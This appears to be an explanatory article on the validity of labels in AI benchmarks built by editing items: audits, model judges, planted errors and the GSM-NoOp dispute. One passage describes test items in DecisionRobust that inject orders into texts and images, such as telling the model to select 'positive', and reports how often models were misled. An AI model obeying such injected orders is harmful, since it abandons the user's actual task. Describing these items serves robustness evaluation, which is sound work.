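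The hospital then has to weight the results by the size of each group. The share of wrong labels in the whole set is 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 1%, or 3%. An unweighted average of the two rates would give 6%.

An audit should also report results for each type of edit separately, because an average can hide one bad type. In the audit by Shihab and colleagues, the invalid rate averaged about 5% across the three types, but was more than twice that for reordered chains. If each type made up a third of the sample, the true rate for reordered chains could plausibly be between 7% and 17%.

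Templates affect precision too, because items from the same template tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a test set has 80 templates and the hospital audits 25 notes from each of eight. The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of the estimate:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of notes per template and ρ is the correlation between errors within a template. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 200 notes are then only as informative as 59 independent ones, and a margin of three points grows to nearly six.

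The hospital can fix this by taking two or three notes from every template. It would still audit about 200 notes, but the sample would cover every template and the margin would return to about three points. It should also spread the sample over source notes, since five edits of one mislabelled note can produce five wrong labels.

### Using models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators often have language models check the items first. *DecisionRobust*, which tests models that choose among fixed options, used two outside models from different developers, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had to recover each text item's original answer. The researchers then selected edits for the final set, and GPT-5 compared the old and new texts and rejected any edit that changed a fact, even if the answer stayed the same. Human reviewers made the final decision.

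Before the check with two models, at least one edit misled the decision model Jev on 69.7% of the source items it had originally answered correctly. Counting only edits that passed the check, the share was 36.6%. For another model, OpenJEV, the share fell from 45.4% to 12.8%.

The totals behind these lower figures include source items with no edits that passed, so the figures are not exactly failure rates on valid items. On a smaller pool containing only edits that passed, Jev's rate was 42.9%.

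The researchers did not apply the check to items where they had added a prompt injection to a text or a question, such as an order to select the answer "positive". They argued that such an order adds no evidence about the correct answer. These items make up 374 of the 515 in the final text set and 120 of the 543 in the image set.

That argument is convincing for a question of general knowledge but weaker for some other tasks. One injection repeats the word "positive" several times after a negative film review, and a reader could take them as part of the review. In a test of a spam filter, a message that gives orders to software might reasonably count as spam. The researchers did leave out one collection of texts because its task is to detect injections.

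They also checked injections written into images, where the added words can cover important details. An image passed if two models could recover the answer from what was still visible. When only the images that passed were counted, one model's failure rate fell from 82.8% to 37.5%. Text added after a passage doesn't cover any of it, so a check there would probably reject fewer items. Checking a sample would show how many it rejects.

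### Comparing model judges with people

Model judges also need to be checked. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested software that translates mathematical reasoning into a formal language that a computer can check. A language model altered 12,784 correct steps to make them false. In three checks, leading models judged that, on average, 97.8% of the alterations had worked. Four people then labelled 219 of the steps and agreed with one of the judges, GPT-5.2, on 95.9%.

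That agreement is weak evidence that the judge can identify failed alterations. If nearly all the alterations worked, a judge that approved every one would agree with people about as often.

In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 rejected an alteration that a person accepted, and in the other two it accepted one that a person rejected. Two mistakes in roughly 210 approvals suggest that at most about 3% of its approvals are wrong. Cornish and colleagues also recalculated their main score without the rejected alterations, and no model's result changed by more than 0.01.

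A model can miss errors in its own work. In the same project, GPT-5.2 sorted statements into definitions, which cannot be true or false, and claims that can be checked. It found no errors when it reviewed its own sorting, but a human review of 200 steps led to a different label for 4.5% of them. Most of these disagreements did not add unsuitable steps to the test.

Xu and colleagues used the same language model to write additions to questions and to check them, and human annotators later rejected about 8% of the successful additions. A model that overlooks a problem while writing an edit may overlook it again while checking.

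### What two agreeing models keep and discard

Keeping only the items for which two models both give the stored label removes many bad items, but it can also remove valid items that are difficult. The table shows an invented test set of 1,000 items, assuming the models make mistakes independently.

| Type of item | Items | Chance that one model gives the stored label | Items kept if both must give it |
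|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, easy | 800 | 98% | 768 |
| Correct label, hard | 150 | 60% | 54 |
| Wrong label | 50 | 20% | 2 |

The filter raises the label validity rate from 95% to 99.8%, but it discards 96 of the 150 hard valid items. If a model gets 5% of the easy items and half of the hard ones wrong, its error rate on valid items falls from 12% to 8% only because the filter made the test easier.

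The two models' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If both models miss the same facts, such as the danger of glipizide to a toddler, they will approve the same wrong labels. If their mistakes overlapped completely, ten wrong labels would survive instead of two.

The main reason to use judges from different model families is that models from one family share training data and methods, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide. The judges should also come from a different family than the model under test. Otherwise, they may discard valid items that the model would fail, which would make it look better than it is. Even different families learn from much of the same text, so the evaluator should measure how often the judges make the same mistakes. This can be done by giving both judges some items with known wrong labels and counting how many both approve.

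The results for *DecisionRobust* show how hard it can be to tell a bad edit from a difficult item. In a task to predict whether a market price will rise or fall, TextFooler's word replacements misled Jev on 85.9% of items, but the share was only 2.8% for edits that passed the check. For a program that changes individual characters, the figures were 16.9% and 12.7%. The judges could evidently recover many of the labels after character changes, so the large drop for TextFooler was probably due to bad edits rather than difficult items.

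Another task is to choose between passages when the right choice depends on a negation. On this task, the check rejected most of the successful edits from both programs. TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.9% to 4.1%, and the rate for character changes fell from 67.3% to 8.2%. The edits may have destroyed the negation, or the judges may have been bad at this task.

An evaluator can tell these apart by first giving the judges the unedited items. If the judges often miss the stored label on those items, their failures on the edited items are weak evidence about the edit. People should also review a random sample of the rejected items. If many are valid, the evaluator can send items that split the judges to experts instead of deleting them automatically.

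## Test sets in which the edit plants an error

An edit that adds a distractor must leave the correct answer unchanged, but an edit that plants an error must make the item wrong or worse, or the label is false. For example, changing "within two days" to "within 48 hours" in the triage plan doesn't make the plan any worse. A model that judges the two versions equally good is right, but its answer is scored as wrong.

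Errors already in the original can also cause problems. Suppose the original plan contains a serious mistake, such as the wrong dose of a drug. If the task is to pick the better version, the label is still correct, because both versions contain the wrong dose and only the edited one contains the planted error. If the task is to decide whether a plan contains an error, the label "no error" is false for the original. If the task is to find the planted error, the model may report the wrong dose instead and be marked incorrect.

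### The same problem in software

Software testers have long faced this problem. In *mutation testing*, they judge a program's tests by planting small bugs and counting how many the tests catch. Each altered copy of the program is a *mutant*, and some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, suppose a loop counts up from 0 by ones while the counter is less than 10. If an edit replaces "less than 10" with "not equal to 10", the loop still stops at 10.

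If an edited program always behaves like the original, it is called an *equivalent mutant*. No test can catch it, so it lowers the tests' score even though they have missed no error. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so people have to inspect some of the mutants that the tests miss.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested whether planted bugs can substitute for real ones, using 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. For 73% of the real bugs, a test that exposed the bug also exposed planted bugs that the other tests had missed. Some of the remaining real bugs, such as a badly chosen algorithm, had no counterpart among the small edits used to plant bugs.

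Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) were more sceptical in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*. Among collections of tests of the same size, they found a weak link between catching mutants (planted bugs) and catching real bugs. The link looks stronger when sizes vary, because larger collections catch more of both. Planted bugs can still show where tests need work, but the share caught poorly predicts the share of real bugs that the tests would catch.

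### Planting a flaw in an experiment

*Tampered ML* applies the idea to research proposals. It has 1,858 pairs, drawn from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for special presentation. Each pair comes with a short research context and a hidden description of the planted flaw. Language models build the pairs in five steps:

1. One model picks a central experiment from the paper and lists its details, marking anything the paper leaves out as unspecified.
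2. The model rewrites the list as a proposal. Several separate model calls vote on whether the list matches the paper and whether the proposal matches the list.
3. The model plans one flaw and makes a small edit that introduces it.
4. The pair has to pass four more checks, or "gates", with one chance of repair.
5. A final filter removes pairs that some models already solve.

| The gate requires that | Fault it guards against |
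|---|---|
| the edited detail differs from everything the paper did | The "flaw" is another version of the experiment that the researchers really ran |
| no single experiment fits both descriptions | The edit changes only the wording, like an equivalent mutant |
| a reader can detect the flaw without the paper | The item leaves out a necessary fact |
| nothing in the prose gives the edit away | A model spots the edit instead of the flaw |

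The median proposal has about 1,050 words, so the median edit of 2.0% is about 21 words. No edit reaches 10%. In a practice item for the human reviewers, the flawed version adjusts the model's settings on the test data, which inflates the model's measured accuracy.

The original need not be perfect, because both versions in a pair share any weakness that the edit leaves alone, as the two plans with the wrong dose do. The relative label is still wrong if the original already had the flaw that the edit was meant to add, or if the edit happens to improve the experiment.

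The gates are good at establishing that the edit changed the experiment, but none directly tests whether it made the experiment worse. The third comes closest, but it takes the intended flaw as given and checks only whether a reader could detect it. Claude Opus 4.6 both planned the flaws and worked on three of these four gates. Deciding whether the flaws were real was therefore largely up to human experts.

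### What the experts found

Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs. Nine experts, all late-stage doctoral students or PhD graduates, reviewed 110 of them, and 83 people recruited through a vendor reviewed the rest.

For each pair, the reviewer first saw the two proposals in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or answered "unclear". The reviewer then learned which version was the original and what the flaw was supposed to be, and judged the pair valid, ambiguous or invalid. To be valid, a pair needed a real and consequential flaw, and the original had to be clearly the better design.

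The reviewers judged 166 of the 210 pairs valid, or 79%. This underestimates the rate for the whole benchmark, because the team deliberately chose many pairs that strong models got wrong. To correct for this, they grouped the pairs by how many of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7) had picked the original in both presentation orders. The last two columns apply each group's rate to the whole benchmark.

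| Models correct | Pairs in benchmark | Reviewed | Valid | Estimated valid in benchmark | Estimated faulty in benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 290 | 79 | 52 (66%) | 191 | 99 |
| 1 of 3 | 229 | 43 | 32 (74%) | 170 | 59 |
| 2 of 3 | 376 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 352 | 24 |
| 3 of 3 | 963 | 41 | 38 (93%) | 893 | 70 |
| Total | 1,858 | 210 | 166 (79%) | 1,606 | 252 |

The estimated label validity rate is therefore

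(290 × 52/79 + 229 × 32/43 + 376 × 44/47 + 963 × 38/41) / 1,858 ≈ 86%,

with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%.

Faulty pairs are most common among those the strong models get wrong. The pairs that all three models missed make up 16% of the benchmark but about 39% of its estimated faults. A strong model may fail on a pair because the planted flaw is subtle or because the edit didn't create one. As in the film review study, selecting items that models get wrong favours faulty ones, so the filter in step five probably raised the share of faulty pairs.

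The estimate depends most on the group with the fewest reviews. Each of the 41 reviews in the last group represents about 23 pairs, so one more rejection there would lower the overall rate by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 in the hardest group. Reviewing more of the easy pairs would narrow the interval fastest. The estimate assumes that the reviewed pairs are typical of their groups, although 82 of the 210 are not in the benchmark and came from a wider pool of papers.

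Of the 44 rejected pairs, reviewers called 27 ambiguous and 17 invalid. In most cases they agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse. They saw the edited version as a defensible alternative, a trade-off, or a problem whose seriousness depended on details missing from the proposal. One wrote, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported". Other edits were too minor to matter, and a few items lacked context or included a wrong explanation of the flaw. These complaints are consistent with what the gates test, since they check for a difference and the reviewers mostly objected to the claim of harm.

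The first-stage choices give some reason for caution about the 86%. Before reviewers knew which version was the original, they chose it in only 59% of pairs. They chose the tampered version in 35% and answered "unclear" in 7%. Weighting the groups as before raises the 59% to only about 62%.

| First choice | Pairs | Later judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 123 | 114 (93%) |
| Tampered version | 73 | 46 (63%) |
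| Unclear | 14 | 6 (43%) |

In 46 pairs, a reviewer preferred the tampered version, read the description of the flaw and accepted that the original was clearly better. The description may have pointed out a real problem that the reviewer had overlooked. It may also have been persuasive because nobody argued for the tampered version. An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving reviewers some harmless edits with equally confident descriptions of invented flaws, and counting how many of the invented flaws they accept.

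Ebadian and colleagues describe the first stage as a way to engage reviewers with the proposals, not a measure of human performance. They chose to cover more pairs rather than collect several opinions on each, so every pair had one reviewer, apart from some spot checks by the team. They therefore didn't measure how often a second reviewer would have agreed. The reviewers' confidence could help decide which pairs need a second reviewer. When reviewers had been highly confident in their first choice, they eventually judged 90% of the pairs valid, compared with 46% (six of 13) when their confidence had been low.

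### Confirming an error and confirming that it matters

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested models that judge "deep research agents", which are AI systems that search for evidence and write long reports. Each of their 472 pairs contains an agent's work and a copy with one planted failure, such as a badly chosen search or an unsupported claim. They had every item checked twice. The original work could contain other errors, but it had to lack the planted type of failure at the place where they made the edit.

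For every pair, two annotators independently checked whether the edited version contained the failure, whether the original did not, and whether the edit had introduced any other major failure. Their agreement was high (kappa of 0.86), and they settled disagreements by discussion.

These conditions confirm that a failure is present but not that it is serious enough to lower an overall score. In the main experiment, a judge scored each version separately and counted as correct only if it gave the original a higher score. A judge could notice one weak claim in a long report and still reasonably give both versions seven out of ten. This may partly explain the models' poor results, which never exceeded 55% overall on any of the three groups of failures.

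The annotators for *Seeing Isn't Believing* applied a stricter standard, marking an edit as valid only if a reliable judge should give the edited answer a lower score. For example, they would probably put an edit that replaces "a red car" with "a crimson car" in their "score invariant" category. As with *Tampered ML*, the originals needed only to be reasonably accurate, because the test is whether the score falls.

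The study kept 992 harmless edits among its 4,089 items. Using the simplest prompt, four models compared original text answers about images with edited versions. They chose the original in 77% to 87% of pairs where the edit added a real error and, on the study's stated measure, in 82% to 87% of pairs where the edit was harmless. Without the harmless edits as a control, the models would have appeared to be finding errors, when they may mostly have preferred the unedited text.

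The study suggests that models tend to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. That alone would not explain a preference for the original answer. Some "harmless" edits may have made the answers slightly worse or less natural to read.

*Tampered ML* has no such control, but Ebadian and colleagues did use another model to check the reasoning in 8,781 cases where a model had picked the original in only one of the two orders. In this check, the reasoning behind the correct choice was rated as identifying the planted flaw and why it mattered in 85.5% of cases. Most of these choices were therefore not just a preference for unedited text.

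### Tasks in which errors are hard to plant

In some tasks, an edit is likely to introduce an error. When Cornish and colleagues altered steps in mathematical reasoning, nearly all the new steps were false. Removing the word "inactive" from an instruction to delete inactive users from a database makes the instruction dangerous.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used the same methods on two kinds of task. A language model damaged another model's answers by reversing cause and effect, omitting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a condition. People then checked 96 of the damaged answers to see whether they were wrong.

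| Task | Answers checked | Damage worked | Damage failed | Borderline or outside the checker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions, such as mathematics and programming | 64 | 59 (92%) | 1 | 4 |
| Creative writing | 32 | 19 (59%) | 13 | 0 |

The samples are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably exists because a story has few facts to get wrong. If an edit moves a character from Paris to Rome, the result is usually just a different story. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left creative writing out of their main results. An evaluator who wants to keep it could plant errors that break an explicit instruction, such as a required ending, because those are errors regardless of the reader's taste.

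Research design falls somewhere between the two. Testing on the training data is plainly wrong, but reasonable researchers defend many other choices, as the reviewers' comments on *Tampered ML* show.

### Planting errors in whole papers

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to list the main claims of papers accepted by a major machine-learning conference and insert errors that undermined those claims. The benchmark has 713 altered papers with one planted error each. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model. The tested model can return up to ten passages, and it succeeds if at least one contains the error or text affected by it.

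This format protects less against a flawed original than a pair does. If a paper already has a worse mistake than the planted one, a good reviewer would list that mistake first. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce this risk, and allowing ten passages reduces it further. GPT-5, the best model they tested, found the planted error 39.1% of the time with ten passages and 9.0% with one. Some of the first choices that missed the planted error may have been real problems in the original papers.

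The model that planted an error also searched the altered paper for errors, and the team discarded the planted error if the model found it. After this and earlier filters, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. Such a filter should favour errors that aren't really errors, but in a human check of 59 papers, 53 of Gemini's errors (90%) and 57 of GPT-5's (97%) were valid. The invalid ones restated an assumption, reworded a simplification or drew attention to a limitation the paper already had. They resemble equivalent mutants, because the text changes but the paper's argument is no weaker.

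In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) edited papers to break the links between their results, conclusions and findings. For example, an edit might turn a correlation into a causal claim, or lower a reported score while the conclusion still relies on the old one. Annotators judged that 90.2% of 92 edited papers had become less sound.

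That rate is uncertain because agreement between the annotators was low. On the 25 papers used to measure agreement, they scored 0.20, where 0 is the level expected from random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had two answers to choose from, that means they agreed about 60% of the time. Some edits only inserted the word "significant", which one reader may take as a false statistical claim and another as ordinary emphasis.

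The study's main result can hold even if some of the edits are faulty. Dycke and Gurevych compared the damaged papers with versions that had only harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. They had automatic reviewers (AI systems that write peer reviews) assess all the versions. The planted flaws did not affect the reviews' scores, tone or attention to soundness significantly more than the harmless changes did. If a tenth of the planted flaws were not flaws, the average effect would shrink by about a tenth, which is too little to hide a large effect. The harmless versions were also needed to interpret the reviews, because the reviews often changed considerably after a change of spelling or layout.

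The validity rates so far are not directly comparable, because the reviewers answered different questions.

| Source | Reviewers had to confirm that | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ebadian and colleagues | the flaw is real and the original is clearly better | 79% (86% after weighting) |
| Xi and colleagues | the edit is a valid scientific error | 90% and 97% |
| Dycke and Gurevych | the edit makes the paper less sound | 90% |
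| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | the damaged answer is wrong | 92% and 59% |

The lowest rate for research papers comes from the strictest question, so it doesn't follow that *Tampered ML* has the worst labels.

### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error can be valid and still be unlike the mistakes that researchers make. Dycke and Gurevych say that their errors probably occur in different proportions from those in real papers. They argue that this limits only good results, because a system that catches planted errors may still miss real ones, while a system that misses planted errors will miss real ones too. That last claim holds only if planted errors are no harder to notice than real ones, and a one-word change in a long paper may be harder to notice than a typical mistake.

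One alternative is to collect real errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built the SPOT benchmark from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published work. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could find it from the paper alone. SPOT contains 91 errors from 83 papers; 59 of the errors led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

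These errors are almost certainly real, but the list of errors in each paper may be incomplete. Son and colleagues count any other problem a model reports as a false alarm. When experts studied the models' reports on two of the papers, they found that one "false alarm" was probably a real error, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. The researchers consider such cases very unlikely, though two papers are weak evidence for that. By contrast, someone who plants an error knows exactly where it is but can't be certain that the edit made the text wrong.

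Real errors also go through a selection of their own. Someone has to notice the problem, and the authors have to admit it.

| Type of error in SPOT | Number |
|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 |
| Duplicated or manipulated figure | 27 |
| Inconsistent data | 18 |
| Statistical reporting | 4 |
| Wrong or mislabelled material | 3 |
| Experimental setup | 2 |

Authors find it hard to defend a broken proof once a reader has pointed it out, but they can argue for years about whether a comparison is weak. Duplicated figures were originally so common that the team limited their number. The set therefore reflects the errors that authors acknowledge, which may differ from those a reviewer finds in new work.

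SPOT also overlaps very little with *Tampered ML*, where every flaw concerns the design of an experiment. The most common type there, at 20.5%, is a comparison in which something else changes along with the factor under study. SPOT has only two errors in experimental setup, too few to tell whether planted design flaws resemble real ones.

The published scores don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's o3, the best model on SPOT in May 2025, found 21.1% of the errors, while GPT-5 found 39.1% on FLAWS later that year. But the models, scientific fields and scoring rules all differ, and SPOT's papers include figures. Both models are also much weaker than those available now. A fair comparison would run the same models on planted and real errors of the same type, in the same format, as the software studies did.

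Don-Yehiya and colleagues come closer to this, though with chatbot answers instead of papers. They asked models to repair answers with planted errors and real answers that users had complained about. Without being told what was wrong, the larger model fixed 86% of the planted errors but only 70% of the real problems. With feedback, the rates rose to 96% and 89%. The planted errors correctly showed that feedback helps, but they made the model look better at repairing answers without it. The exact gap is uncertain, because the automatic grader agreed well with people on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real problems (0.24).

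Pairs also differ from ordinary reviewing because a real proposal doesn't arrive with a nearly identical copy. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored each proposal in *Tampered ML* separately than when it saw the two together. The best, Claude Opus 5, gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, with ties counting as half. The two methods also agreed only weakly about which pairs a model could solve. The separate scores are therefore more relevant to a buyer who wants a model to screen single proposals, even though the comparison within a pair gives the more reliable label.

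## How wrong labels distort a reported score

Even a careful audit leaves some wrong labels in a test set. Their effect on a model's score depends on how common they are and on what the model answers on the mislabeled examples.

### The arithmetic

Let *e* be the share of edited items with a wrong label and *a* the model's accuracy on the other items. Let *b* be how often the model's answer matches the label when the label is wrong. The reported score is then

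*s* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*.

Wrong labels therefore lower the score by *e*(*a* − *b*), or raise it if *b* is larger than *a*.

Suppose 5% of the hospital's edited triage notes have wrong labels, because an added sentence such as "She takes metformin" changed the correct decision. Two models each get 90% of the unedited notes right. The first ignores harmless additions and changes its decision when an addition matters. It still gets 90% of the correctly labelled notes right. But it never matches an outdated label, so *b* is zero and its score falls to 85.5%, which makes it look fragile even though it has made no new mistakes.

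The second model ignores every added sentence, so its answers don't change and its score stays at 90%. It looks perfectly robust, although it has missed the metformin.

A model can also match wrong labels because it has seen the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes 31 programming tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it drew on the software's release notes for the setting. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points.

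Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a similar case among reward models, which score other models' answers. One of them matched 78% of the wrong labels Land detected, compared with 38% for its peers. If a tenth of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would put the model four points ahead of a peer that was equally accurate on the correctly labeled items.

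### Small drops are the most exposed

Suppose a model gets 90% of the unedited notes right, 2% of the edited notes have wrong labels, and *b* is zero. If its score on the edited notes is 20 points lower, at 70%, its accuracy on the valid notes is 70 / 0.98, or 71.4%, so wrong labels account for 1.4 of the 20 points. If its score is two points lower, at 88%, its accuracy on the valid notes is 89.8%, and wrong labels account for 1.8 of the two points.

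A test set that is good enough for one model can therefore be useless for a better one. As models improve, their real drops in score shrink, but the number of wrong labels stays the same. Even a perfect model would score only 1 − *e*. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on one Arabic benchmark to about 96%.

### Wrong labels collect among the failures

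The share of a model's failures that have a wrong label is

*e*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *s*).

With 5% wrong labels and *b* at zero, this share rises quickly as the model gets better.

| Accuracy on valid items | Reported score | Failures with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 12% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |

If an evaluator keeps only the items that a strong model fails, most labels in the resulting test set could be wrong. This is why the pairs that strong models missed in *Tampered ML* contained so many of its faults.

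Audits of ordinary benchmarks show the same concentration. Three experts had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI selected the final 500. OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flaws in the other 362.

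In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or its automatic grader and the other four to the model. In one case, the grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18.

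Checking labels only on the items a model fails can raise its score but never lower it. Suppose a model passes 900 of 1,000 items, and reviewers find that 40 of the 100 failures were correct answers with wrong labels. The corrected score is 94%. If 18 of the 900 passes had wrong labels, the model's answers to those were wrong and its true score is 92.2%. The audit in *Jais 3* has a related gap. It uses models to choose which items to review, so it misses faults in items where every screening model's answer matches the label.

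Land's method is another way to choose items for review. It uses item response theory, a technique from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. A question that strong test-takers miss more often than weak ones may be mislabeled. Of the items the method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest.

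Once people know that a benchmark has many wrong labels, they may also dismiss every remaining failure as noise. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems.

### GSM-NoOp

The dispute over GSM-NoOp shows how much a reported score can depend on the labels. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. For GSM-NoOp, they added to each problem a clause that seemed relevant but was not supposed to change the answer.

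In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Every model did much worse on GSM-NoOp. The last column below, calculated from the equation, gives the share of wrong labels that would produce the whole drop if the model never matched a wrong label and did as well as before on the other items.

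| Model | Score without the clause | Score with the clause | Wrong labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 34% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 78% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into calculations without understanding them. For example, models often treated a "discount" as a multiplication regardless of context. The researchers suggested that models imitate solutions from their training data, where nearly every number in a problem matters.

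The table shows how wrong labels could also explain GPT-4o's score. If the added clause had changed the correct answer in about 34% of the problems, the model could have reasoned as well as before and still scored 63.1%. The 34% is only an illustration, because the researchers haven't released GSM-NoOp and outsiders can't count how many of its clauses change the answer.

The differences between models also limit this explanation, because all the models were scored against the same labels. If no model ever matched a wrong label, o1-preview's score of 77.4% means that at most 22.6% of the labels were wrong. That share would have lowered GPT-4o's score to about 73% and Phi-3-mini's to about 62%, leaving most of Phi-3-mini's drop unexplained. Wrong labels could explain more only if o1-preview often matched them, which could happen if the clauses were ambiguous and o1-preview tended to ignore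 those clauses.

At least one published example is open to dispute. A loaf of sourdough costs $9 and a muffin $3, and the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The literal answer is $60, since giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39. The models were probably wrong, but "if" suggests that the donation should affect the answer.

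Wrong labels can't fully explain why models make mistakes on problems with distractors in general, because models also made more mistakes as Yang and colleagues added distractors in GSM-DC, where the labels are calculated.

### The 2026 re-run

A 2026 re-run of the GSM-NoOp experiment tested whether the drop remained after the added clauses were checked for relevance. The team didn't have the original data, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus then rated each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 judged 117 of them (12.4%) truly irrelevant, while Opus judged 36% truly irrelevant. Agreement between the two models was low (kappa = 0.32).

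The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unaudited problems, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. On the problems that passed the audit, accuracy fell by zero to two points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero, whichever auditor chose the problems.

The team concluded that the models were sensibly using information that might have mattered, since people rarely mention a number in a maths problem for no reason. Some of the clauses support this conclusion better than others.

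| Added clause | Audit | Does it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" | Passed | No |
| "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off" (the question is about a later period) | Passed | No |
| "3 of Qasim's baskets were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers" | Rejected | Probably, if the question asks for his points |
| "last month they were on sale for €12 each" | Rejected | Not if the question asks about today's price |
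| "last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each" | Rejected | Not if the question is about this season |

The audit rejected a clause if a reasonable solver *might* use it, which is a broader test than whether the label is wrong. A careful reader can ignore last month's price for the same reason they can ignore Luis's days off in February. Some of the rejected problems may therefore have been hard but correctly labeled.

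The arithmetic points the same way. Suppose GPT-4o scored about 63% on all the new problems, as in 2024, and 95% on those that GPT-5.5 passed. Its answers must then have matched the stored label on

(0.63 − 0.124 × 0.95) / 0.876 ≈ 58%

of the rejected problems. With Opus's verdicts, the figure is about 45%. If the rejected clauses had nearly all changed the answer, a good model would rarely have matched the old one. The rejection rate of 88% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels were wrong.

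The choice of auditors is another weakness. Opus 4.6 wrote the distractors and took the test, and a Claude Opus model helped audit the distractors. More importantly, language models used as auditors may tend to reject the clauses that confuse language models, which would remove the effect under study.

The low kappa is less worrying than it looks. If it measures agreement on whether to pass or reject each problem, then Opus also passed roughly 102 of the 117 problems that GPT-5.5 passed, and the two auditors disagreed mainly about some 240 others that only Opus passed. The drop was also close to zero on the larger set that Opus passed, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's very strict standard.

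With 117 problems and an accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about four points, and it is wider when problems share a template. The result can rule out a drop of 30 points on the audited problems, but not a drop of three. It is also uncertain how closely the new distractors resemble the originals, because different mixtures of fair and faulty clauses can produce the same average drop.

The re-run makes GSM-NoOp weak evidence that GPT-4o could not reason, but it doesn't show how much of the 2024 drop came from bad clauses. A better test would have people solve a random sample of the unaudited problems without knowing which clause was new. If nearly all the people gave the stored answer to a problem that models failed, the problem would be fair and the models' failure would be real.

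It would also help to tell models that some of the information might be irrelevant, as suggested by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), who reanalysed the original results. If the drop then disappeared, the models had probably been guessing what the questioner wanted. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried something similar by showing models eight solved problems in which the solution ignored the extra clause. Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse, which counts against that explanation for those two models. Both are small, so the result may not apply to GPT-4o.

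### Sampling noise is a separate problem

The main GSM-Symbolic test changes only names and numbers and adds no irrelevant clauses. Most models scored lower on the new versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues also took as a sign of weak reasoning. Critics questioned whether these drops were larger than chance would produce.

When Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately, only three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. On GSM-NoOp, every model did significantly worse. So chance can't explain the GSM-NoOp drop, however accurate its labels are.

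In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) ran 20 of the models again. Eight showed a significant drop in score when tested individually. One false alarm is expected by chance in 20 tests, and after the researchers corrected for this, only phi-2 still had a significant drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

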